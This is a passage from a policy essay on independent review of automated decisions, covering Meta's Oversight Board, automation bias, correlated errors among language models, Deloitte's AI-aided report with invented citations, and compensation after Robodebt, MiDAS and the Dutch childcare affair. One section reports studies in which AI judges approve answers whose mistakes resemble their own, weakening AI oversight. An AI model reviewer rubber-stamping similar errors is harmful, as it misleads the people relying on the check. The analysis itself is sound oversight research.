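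Meta wants to know how to judge a user's intentions from a profile alone. The answer could affect many accounts, so the Board can examine a possible rule error even though nobody contested the original decision. The Appeals Centre cannot choose cases this way and has to wait for a complaint.

The Board had already raised "due process concerns" about how Meta handles account bans, as Bell (2026) reported in June in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. By June, the Appeals Centre had received thousands of disputes about Meta's bans but had been able to examine very few.

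Meta acts on much of the Oversight Board's advice, but the two measure the share differently. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts the share that it had agreed to implement, or to consider implementing, at 80%. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) found implementation or progress on 74% of more than 300 recommendations, using a method that requires Meta to prove it has implemented them. The Board's figure is the better guide to what Meta has done, because Meta's includes recommendations it only agreed to consider.

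After the Board issued guidance, Meta began giving more specific notices to users whose posts it removes following a government report that they are illegal. Meta reports that the share of these users who received a notice rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. A dispute body that rules on one post at a time would struggle to bring about such a change.

The Board's weakness is that it decides only the cases it selects, which leaves many users without a decision, however strong their complaints. Its authority also depends on an arrangement that Meta chose to create and still funds, whereas in the EU, legislation gives users the right to use a dispute body.

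### India's Grievance Appellate Committees

Unlike European dispute bodies, India's Grievance Appellate Committees can issue orders that platforms must follow. The government created the committees by amending its rules for online platforms in 2022, and the first three opened in 2023. A user who disagrees with a decision by a platform's grievance officer has 30 days to appeal online, and the committee aims to decide within another 30 days.

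The central government appoints each committee's chair and two other members, so the committees are independent of the platforms but not of the government, which often wants platforms to remove posts. This may not matter to a user who wants a fake profile taken down, but someone whose post criticised a minister has more reason to worry, because a biased committee could order the platform to keep the post offline and the platform would have to obey.

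## Reviewers who rely on AI themselves

A dispute body can have its own money, staff and legal powers and still repeat a platform's mistakes if it checks posts with a similar AI model. A tribunal member who reads a program's risk score before opening the file may also repeat the program's mistakes. The independence of such a review depends on how the reviewer uses AI. An official may see the system's answer before deciding, a model may check its own decision, or an outside body may use a different model.

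### An official who sees the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output instead of looking for other information. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) explain in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* that it can cause two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when an officer confirms Nadia's debt simply because the program calculated it. An officer makes an omission error by missing something because the program did not flag it, such as the other worker's payslip in Nadia's file.

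A 2012 review of 74 papers found the bias in many fields, but few of the studies involved public officials. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three later experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, with 2,854 participants in the Netherlands. Participants acted as school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. For each teacher, they read a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of performance. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a person.

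Participants were no more likely to follow the number when they thought an algorithm, rather than a person, had produced it. The civil servants in the third experiment were less likely to follow the algorithm. The researchers attribute this to the childcare benefits affair, which had just been in the news. The design compares trust in a machine with trust in a person, so it would not detect people who defer too readily to both.

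In the second experiment, however, participants relied more on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name than when the name was Dutch. Reviewers with the same bias could correct many of a system's errors and still leave those that match their prejudices.

The strongest evidence from real casework comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial (sample of 4,681) in which some caseworkers saw an algorithm's predictions while choosing which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The caseworkers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm but did not follow the algorithm mechanically. However, they were making first decisions, and reviewing a decision that a machine has already made may be harder.

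People also ignore good advice. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Training reviewers to distrust AI could therefore replace some errors with others.

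The type of participant seems to explain much of the disagreement between studies of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their work.

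This is encouraging for tribunals, but experts can also be short of time. Kazim and Tomlinson report that people rely more on a system when they have several tasks at once or when its output is hard to verify, even if they do not trust it much. A Centrelink officer with a queue of cases and a printout full of acronyms faces both problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An agency would therefore learn more by testing its own reviewers than by relying on laboratory results.

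### A model that checks its own decision

A language model, unlike a fixed program, can give a different answer when an agency runs it again on the same data, but its mistakes vary much less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors in two estimates from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly.

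Models can also miss their own mistakes even when they have the knowledge to correct them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed models the same errors either as part of their own answer or as text from someone else. The models corrected far fewer when the errors appeared to be their own, and the average "blind spot", a measure of this gap, was 64.5%. Most of these models were older and had little training in checking their work, so the figure may be lower for current ones.

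One remedy is to open a new session in which the model sees the decision but not the conversation that led to it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reported that this improved error detection, but Song found weaker evidence in a later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). After Song excluded one run of doubtful origin and recalculated the results, new sessions scored 28.6% and the original sessions 27.1% on a measure that rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. The difference was not statistically significant.

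Checking a decision in a new AI session takes little effort, so it is still worth doing. But an agency that calls this a second opinion is exaggerating, because the model and its training are the same.

### How researchers measure shared mistakes

An outside body might avoid this problem by using another company's model. Whether this works depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Their overall agreement is a poor measure of this because two accurate models agree mostly on correct answers.

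Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*). Two models guessing among three wrong options would match a third of the time. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average. On another, with 349 models and usually more options per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

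Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. A review body that buys the best model from a rival company may therefore get less independence than it expects.

Another method corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. If the results in fact match on 91%, the models have half of the possible extra agreement:

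(91 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.5

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each option. They too found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

They then had nine models mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This was partly because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In an appeal, a reviewing model could approve a wrong decision because it would have made the same one.

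Later studies found the same problem in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also shared errors with a different kind of AI judge. The overlap remained even with each company's more advanced models.

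Legal questions are closer to a tribunal's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

### What a second model adds

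Suppose an agency's model decides 1,000 claims, each a simple yes or no, and gets 100 wrong. An outside body checks them all with a different model that is just as accurate. If *p* is each model's error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share of claims that both get wrong is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven model families. At that correlation, two models that are each wrong on 10% of 1,000 claims would both be wrong on 45 of them (4.5%). The table compares this with unrelated errors and with a correlation of 0.8.

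| Correlation between errors | Wrong decisions the second model accepts | Wrong decisions it disputes | Correct decisions it disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.39 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 | 18 |

The second model disputes as many correct decisions as wrong ones because it is no more accurate than the first. If its answers replaced the agency's, there would still be 100 errors, although some would affect different people. The second model helps only if someone examines the disagreements. With a correlation of 0.39, a careful person would check 110 claims and correct 55. The other 45 errors would remain, and the agency could say that two separate models had agreed on each one.

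Adding more models helps surprisingly little. For *k* models, Kohli estimates the number of independent votes they are worth as:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

By this measure, the nine models count as about 2.2 votes. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

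In Kohli's main test, models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence, so the figures should not be applied directly to benefit claims. But the small models that made numerical estimates did even worse by the same formula. Thirty answers from one model would count as about 1.1 independent answers, and answers from 30 different models as about 1.65.

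A different model can still find errors that the first one misses. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. When another company's leading model did one of the two reviews, this rose to 56.7%. Two reviews by that other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from using a better reviewer than a different one. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

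### The Deloitte review of jobseeker penalties

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check the IT system behind its penalties for jobseekers. The review cost A$440,000, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the same system on its own initiative, and its *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined the automated cancellations described earlier.

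Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the legislation and the department's policies. The department agreed to let Deloitte use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the code. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte disclosed that, just before delivering its report, it had also used AI to shorten a summary of *Amato*, the court case that ended Robodebt's income averaging, and to complete its citations.

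The July 2025 report cited several works that did not exist. Department staff had looked at the footnotes only days before. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) contain their list of 12 formatting problems, all involving broken links or page numbers. The list did not mention the invented sources.

A welfare academic noticed the false references and told a journalist, who contacted the department on 22 August. Deloitte replied that day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist pointed out that the report also quoted words the judge in *Amato* had never written, from paragraphs that did not exist. The false quotation was a serious mistake in a review of whether a welfare system followed the law. Deloitte later rewrote the summary of the case.

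Deloitte's staff were trained to check AI output against the original sources. They reviewed the output but caught only some of the errors. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte's first corrections were also unconvincing. The report had cited different pages of one nonexistent book in six footnotes, and Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations with the same real book chapter. A source found afterwards may support a claim, but it cannot show that the reviewer had evidence for the claim when writing the report.

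Checking by hand was not foolproof either. The department went through the report's references one by one and marked two citations of the same Terry Carney article as accurate, although they named different journals and at least one was probably wrong.

In correspondence published by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a senior official objected that Deloitte had not told the department that AI had caused the errors. She demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587, a little over a fifth of the price. Deloitte refunded it, according to Compliance Week's *AI hallucinations in Deloitte Australia report highlight important role for compliance*. The department published a corrected report in October 2025 and replaced that version in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

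Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings. That may be true, because the known errors arose when the firm wrote up the review, not when it analysed the code. But outsiders cannot easily repeat that analysis, so they have to trust that the firm did it carefully, and the false references are a reason to doubt that it did.

The system's reliability still matters to jobseekers. Brookes (2026) reported in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* that some of the most severe penalties would resume in late October 2026, after a suspension of more than two years. The department promised IT changes and better guidance, but welfare advocates said it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

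Disclosing the use of AI does not prevent such errors. In another report, on merging universities in Western Australia, Deloitte stated that it had used AI for research, summaries and proofreading. The report still contained false references, and Stanciuc writes that it gave A$399 million as the total of two costs that added up to A$659 million. The state government asked for a refund in October 2026.

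### What AI can do for a reviewer

The main argument for using AI in review is that it can process more decisions than staff can read. The department's review staff could not read every tribunal decision during Robodebt, but a language model could have sorted them by the reason the agency lost and grouped the hundreds that rejected income averaging. A lawyer could then have read a few from each group and decided whether the agency had misunderstood the law.

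Mistakes do less harm in this kind of search than in a final decision. If the model groups unrelated cases, the lawyer wastes some time. If it misses a pattern, the lawyer is no worse off than before, as long as staff keep looking for problems in other ways. The search can also cover decisions that tribunals never see because nobody appealed them.

Consistency is a weaker argument for using AI in review. Two officials may treat identical claims differently because one is tired or inexperienced, and a model might reduce that variation. But consistency also spreads mistakes, as it did in the Dutch childcare cases, and a model's error about a statute could spread much faster.

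Some uses of AI in review are already routine. Song notes that AI coding assistants now include tools that have one model review another's work. Deloitte used AI to analyze code in an outside review of a government system. EU law allows social media platforms to use automation to help with complaints, as long as automation alone doesn't decide them. The child protection trial gives the best reason for optimism, since caseworkers achieved better results with an algorithm than without one.

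### Testing whether the second look is independent

Reviewers should record a provisional answer before they see the first result. Song describes a small pilot in which AI reviewers that could see earlier conclusions merely confirmed them. A person handling an appeal usually knows that the claimant lost, but the agency can still hide the risk score and the model's reasoning until the reviewer has examined the evidence. To measure the score's effect, the agency could show it at the start in a random half of cases and compare the decisions.

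The reviewer also needs different evidence, because a new model often makes the same mistake with the same file. No model could have worked out Daniel's fortnightly earnings from his yearly total, but his payslips would have shown them. If the reading of the law is disputed, the reviewer should start from the statute and relevant rulings instead of the agency's manual. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from source material, because agreement between models does not provide it.

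Presenting the same information differently helps a little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn descriptions of software tasks into formal specifications. Two wrong specifications were less likely to be wrong in the same way if the models had written them in different formal languages. The average rate of matching errors fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. Most of the overlap remained on the first set, so rewording a claim is a poor substitute for asking the claimant about it.

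Finally, someone should check a random sample by hand, including cases where the models agree. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.39, the two models agree on 890 claims and are both wrong on 45 of them. A random sample of 200 of these claims would contain about ten errors. The checker should work from the original evidence without seeing either model's answer, then look for a common cause among the errors.

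## Reopening past decisions and compensating people

When a court or an audit finds an error in a rule, the decisions already made under that rule stay in force until somebody reopens them. The organisation has to pause enforcement, find everyone affected, recalculate or cancel the decisions, pay people and let them contest the result. Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined its fraud findings one by one. Australia refunded Robodebt repayments in bulk and later compensated people through a class action. The Dutch government assesses every parent who comes forward.

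### Pausing enforcement

An organisation has little reason to wait for proof that a debt is wrong before it stops collecting, because it can stop within days and start again if the debt proves sound. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to identify fraud by claimants and set the penalties, often without any employee taking part. The agency stopped letting MiDAS make these findings alone in August 2015, but it did not then stop collecting on the old ones. About 17 months later, in January 2017, a federal judge approved an agreement to halt that collection until staff had reviewed the findings, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

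An outsider should check that the pause covers every method of collection. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) describes deductions from later benefits, seized tax refunds and money taken from bank accounts. An agency could stop sending letters and still collect in all of these ways.

### Finding everyone affected

The organisation can search its own files, but if it defines the affected group too narrowly, some affected people will never hear from it. An outsider should check the definition and test a sample of the cases it excludes.

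Sander Levin, a member of Congress, requested the first re-examination of Michigan's cases, according to another report by the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency carried it out with the US Department of Labor and cleared 20,965 of 22,427 cases, or 93%, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports. Levin then called for a review of the remaining cases. The agency announced in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that it was also re-examining findings that MiDAS had started but staff had later worked on.

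The final count appears in SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from a Michigan business association.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 | 62,784 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% | 70% |
| Reversed | About 34,000 | About 9,900 | 43,928 |
| Upheld | About 6,000 | About 12,700 | About 18,900 |

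The 93% reversal rate in early news reports covers only the first batch of findings. If a computer alone made every finding in that batch, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the remaining findings. It would have been a mistake to stop after the first batch and assume that findings were correct if an employee had worked on them.

Nobody had appealed any of the 62,784 findings, so the appeals process would not have corrected them. The agency's list may also have been unreliable at first, because Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives 53,633 flagged cases, about 9,000 fewer than the final review covered.

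People had to register to receive compensation under the latest Robodebt settlement. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave a deadline of March 2026, though the court later accepted registrations until mid-May. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Beach puts the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000, so fewer than three in ten are likely to receive anything. Leftover money goes back to the government, which therefore has no financial reason to look for people who did not register.

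### Cancelling in bulk or recalculating each case

Recalculation separates false debts from real ones, but it takes time and often requires evidence that people no longer have. Bulk cancellation is quick but forgives some debts that people really owe.

Suppose that the average debt is *D*, that people really owe a share *g* of it, and that reassessing one case costs *c*. Recalculation can save at most *g* × *D* per case, so it is worth the money only if:

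*g* × *D* > *c*

In the five Robodebt complaints that the Ombudsman described in 2017, the average debt was A$3,242, and people still owed 7.5% of it after reassessment. Recalculating debts like these would be worthwhile only if it cost less than A$242 per debt, the average amount still owed. If people had still owed half, the limit would have been about A$1,620. This calculation leaves out the months people spend waiting for a new decision, which are another reason to cancel the debts instead.

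A sample can show whether to cancel a whole group of decisions or review each one. If Michigan had cancelled every finding made by computer alone, it would have cleared about 34,000 cases in which people were wrongly accused, along with about 6,000 that it later upheld. That seems a good tradeoff when the accusation is fraud. The agency upheld more of the findings that staff had worked on than it reversed, so individual review made more sense for those.

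Many of the reversals also shared a cause. By May 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 findings in the second batch, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged quarterly wages. The agency could have searched for cases with averaged wages first and dealt with them together.

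An organisation can redo the calculations itself, but someone outside the organisation should check the new method against the statute before it is applied to thousands of people. If the new method is also unlawful, the organisation will have to start again.

### Paying for the harm

Returning the money is the easier part of compensating people. Michigan's agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Many people received nothing back, presumably because they had not yet paid. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports that after the first batch of cases, the agency was refunding only 2,571 people. A separate class action in the state courts sought damages.

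The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 people. It refunded what it had collected and cancelled the rest. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest, including legal costs.

The claimants had agreed to that sum without seeing much of the evidence. The royal commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two claimants sought to appeal, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million in legal costs.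 The Federal Court approved the deal in June 2026.

Most claimants can now choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. People who repaid money they did not owe can take A$1,750 without giving evidence. Others with an averaged debt can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. Claimants who choose an individual assessment can receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for other non-financial harm, plus any proven financial losses.

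The fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individual payments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Someone with A$6,000 in provable losses would wait at least another year for the extra A$4,250 and would have to find evidence of those losses.

A fixed sum works fairly well here because government records show who had an averaged debt and who repaid it. The payments are affordable partly because so few people registered. Paying A$1,750 to all 381,000 people from whom the government collected money would cost A$667 million, more than the whole compensation fund, though the actual total would be lower because some of them qualify for only A$1,000.

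### The Dutch compensation operation

The Dutch operation has had to decide who was a victim as well as how much to pay. Its recovery organisation is part of Toeslagen, which made the original demands. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the organisation had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

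Each parent gets a quick first test, then a full assessment that includes the parent's own account. Compensation for financial harm is 25% of the amount the parent wrongly lost. Compensation for distress is €500 for every half-year from the first bad news until the decision, so it grows as the assessment takes longer. The minimum total is €30,000. A parent who lost €9,000 and waited 12 years would get €2,250 for financial harm and €12,000 for distress. With the €9,000 itself added, the total is €23,250, so the parent would receive the €30,000 minimum instead. About 60% of recognised parents received no more than €30,000, and the average was €40,418.

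The quick test was a poor substitute for the full assessment. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government reports that 14,805 parents, about a third of everyone recognised, failed the quick test but passed the full assessment. The quick test was not necessarily wrong in every case, because the full assessment may have been too generous.

The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government has budgeted €11.3 billion. Only a little over €1.7 billion of the spending was compensation under the €30,000 scheme and the full assessment. The operation also takes over parents' debts, funds support from municipalities and compensates children.

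Paying €30,000 to all 69,577 applicants without assessing anyone would have cost about €2.1 billion, which is less than €400 million above the cost of those two forms of compensation. State secretary Sandra Palmen puts the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). The comparison makes the flat payment look better than it would have been, because about 17,000 parents were due more than €30,000 and an offer of that size with no check would have attracted many more claims. The government had at first expected only several thousand victims.

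### Twenty thousand payments in doubt

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) attributes the estimate to seven people close to the operation and to internal emails and memos. At €30,000 each, the payments would total at least €600 million.

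The dispute is about whether Toeslagen sent parents a warning letter before stopping their allowance. If it had stopped an allowance without warning, the recovery organisation treated this as bias and recognised the parent as a victim. The organisation could not find most letters sent before 2017, so it believed parents who said they had received none. Palmen explains this policy in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The assumption that the records were incomplete came from manually handled fraud cases, and the organisation extended it to letters that Toeslagen had produced in bulk by computer.

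The reasoning was understandable at first, because parents had already suffered when the state trusted its own files over their word, and parliament broadly supported believing them. But staff repeatedly warned that it was implausible for so many letters to be missing. In the summer of 2024 the organisation received firm evidence that a register of letters and replies existed, and Toeslagen was still using that register in its daily work. Government auditors have since found no reason to doubt its accuracy, NL Times reports.

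NRC's figure is an estimate. A registered letter does not prove that a parent was wrongly recognised, because assessors stopped looking once they had found one ground for compensation. The ministry will not reclaim money from parents who applied honestly, which is fair because they relied on the government's decision. But the generous policy also helped to delay support for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

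An independent outside committee reviewed the operation's proposed refusals but not its proposed awards. It examined 34,510 proposed refusals and disagreed with just over 3% of those it saw in 2025. No parent had a reason to appeal against an award.

### The foundation's route

Parents can claim more if, for example, they lost a job, a home or their health because of the affair. About 19,000 had applied by March 2026, and about 3,300 of them had received compensation. Parents can use the ministry's online service, MijnHerstel, or go to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where they tell their story to a "listening writer". Both routes offer fixed sums for particular events, and parents have to show that an event plausibly happened but do not have to prove it.

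SGH was originally meant to reach 14,000 settlements in 2025, but it reached just over 1,300. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that in September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675. MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month, about three times as fast as SGH. Even so, four in five parents choose SGH. Many probably don't trust the ministry, though some may prefer talking to a person over filling in a form.

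A parent who thinks the fixed offer is too low can ask for an individual calculation. This takes longer and can produce a lower sum, and the parent cannot then return to the fixed offer. The rule discourages weak claims, but it also pressures parents with large losses and poor records to accept too little.

SGH's settlements still need to be checked, even though it is independent of the ministry. About two-thirds of its settlements since the pilot phase exceed €60,000. The ministry stopped examining each damages statement in August 2025 to save time, and now checks quality outside the individual cases. An auditor independent of both SGH and the ministry should also check quality in this way.

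### Letting people contest the result

The organisation can correct simple mistakes when people point them out, but someone outside it should make the final decision. In Michigan, people had to receive a new notice if the agency upheld the fraud finding against them. Robodebt claimants can ask for a reassessment within 60 days, but their request goes to the same law firm that made the first assessment.

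Dutch parents can file an objection with the recovery organisation, then go to court. By the end of 2025 they had filed 19,903 objections, and 8,703 were still open. Of the objections that ended in a formal decision, 37% succeeded at least in part, usually because the sum was wrong or the organisation had not assessed one of the years. Only 92 parents won recognition as victims at the objection stage.

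A committee advises on many of the objections, but the state secretary appoints its members. The recovery organisation usually follows the committee's advice. It counted 24 cases since September 2025 in which it departed from the advice to the parent's disadvantage. It does not count departures in the parent's favour, so nobody can tell from its figures whether it departs from advice mainly to save money.

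Delay is the larger problem. The committee alone takes 21 weeks on average once it has a complete file, while the law normally allows 12 weeks for the whole decision, plus a six-week extension. Courts have set the recovery organisation 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it has missed 14,083 of them. It has paid more than €59 million in penalties for late decisions. Parents receive some money for the wait as a result of the court orders, but the orders do not provide the staff needed to decide the cases.

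The backlog now threatens the government's plan to make offers to all parents with further damages by the end of 2027. In an October 2026 letter, published on 1848.nl as *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), Palmen attributed this to slow progress on both objections and damages claims. NL Times' *Council of State concerned compensation scheme for child benefits scandal victims* (2021) reports that the Council of State had warned the cabinet as early as 2021 that the process had become too complex.

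### Should the organisation that erred run the repair?

The best argument for leaving the repair to the organisation is that only it has the records of whom it decided against, what it collected and where to send the refund. Michigan's agency finished its review in August 2017, seven months after announcing that it would cover the remaining cases. An outside body would have needed the same files and more time to understand them. Even in the Robodebt settlement, where the claimants' own law firm runs the scheme, the government supplies the data used to assign each person to a category.

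This is a good reason for the organisation to search its files and send the payments, but a weaker reason for it to decide who qualifies. The Dutch recovery organisation had access to Toeslagen's systems but for years did not use the register of letters. The Australian government held documents that would have strengthened the claimants' case in 2021, and these came out only because a royal commission could demand them.

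The organisation's own interests can also lead it to refuse or approve claims wrongly. Michigan's agency stood to lose money by reversing its findings. In the Netherlands, NRC's sources say that politicians and senior officials feared another accusation of treating parents unfairly. An outside reviewer who looks only for wrongful refusals will miss wrongful approvals.

An outsider hired to do the work may also lack capacity, as SGH does, or have its own interest in the work. The Robodebt law firm expects to spend about A$57 million on administration, or roughly A$455 for each registered claimant. Beach therefore ordered quarterly reports to an independent costs assessor, and another to the court when spending reaches 80% of the estimate.

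Random checks of both awards and refusals would be the most useful safeguard for eligibility decisions. A random sample is enough to estimate how many parents were wrongly compensated, although the Dutch ministry says it cannot reach a sound conclusion about the number without reassessing every file. It would need to do that only to identify them. If an independent auditor reassessed 400 randomly chosen awards and found 46% of them wrong, the true share would probably be within five percentage points of that, which would mean about 18,000 to 22,000 parents. The auditor could do this without taking money from anyone, and could have done it in the first year, when the government could still change the policy for later applicants.

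## What current law requires

Most laws on automated decisions direct people who want to challenge a decision to the organisation that made it. Several also let an outside body examine the system, but that body usually cannot decide the person's claim.

The table shows the law as of early December 2026 and covers only what each law adds. A benefits claimant may also have a right of appeal under social security law, and people in the EU can take disputes with platforms to the dispute bodies described earlier.

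| Law | Must the organisation explain? | Must it look again? | Can an outsider change the result? | Can an outsider examine the whole system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Yes, if the decision is fully automated | Usually | Regulators and courts can enforce data law | Yes, the data protection authority |
| EU AI Act, Articles 77, 85 and 86 | Yes, for listed high-risk uses, in practice from December 2027 | No | No | Yes, several public authorities |
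| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes, if no person was meaningfully involved | Yes, and it must answer data complaints | Regulators and courts can enforce data law | Yes, the data protection regulator |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes, in more detail if the impact is higher | No, but it must tell people how to challenge the decision | Only through existing appeals and courts | Experts review some systems before launch |
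| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, from January 2027 | Yes, within 30 days | Yes, where "commercially reasonable" | No | The attorney general can enforce the law, but it requires no audits |
| Australia's recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, accepted but still in progress in November 2024 | A general explanation online | A "clear path" to review | Only the existing tribunal and courts | Yes, if the government creates or expands an audit body |

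### Which decisions the laws cover

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to or that legislation authorises.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes many decisions that involve a person. In the Dutch childcare affair, staff examined the files that the risk model selected, so Toeslagen could have argued that Article 22 did not apply. The Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in the credit score case described earlier by treating the score itself as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

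Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. The new rules apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". They allow most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, but set stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a program's output need only "materially influence" a decision about something like a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit for the law to apply. California's new rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, apply only where a business uses the output without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

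The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in its Annex III, including welfare eligibility, credit scoring and recruitment. But the Act does not treat a program as AI if it only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme would probably fall outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR applies whether or not the automated processing involves machine learning.

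Colorado's law excludes content moderation and fraud prevention technology. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate rules on insurance algorithms, and it exempts most decisions by health plans. The law would therefore not cover many of the refusals and account bans discussed in earlier sections. EPIC, an American privacy group, writes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries likely to use these systems are exempt.

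### What the person learns

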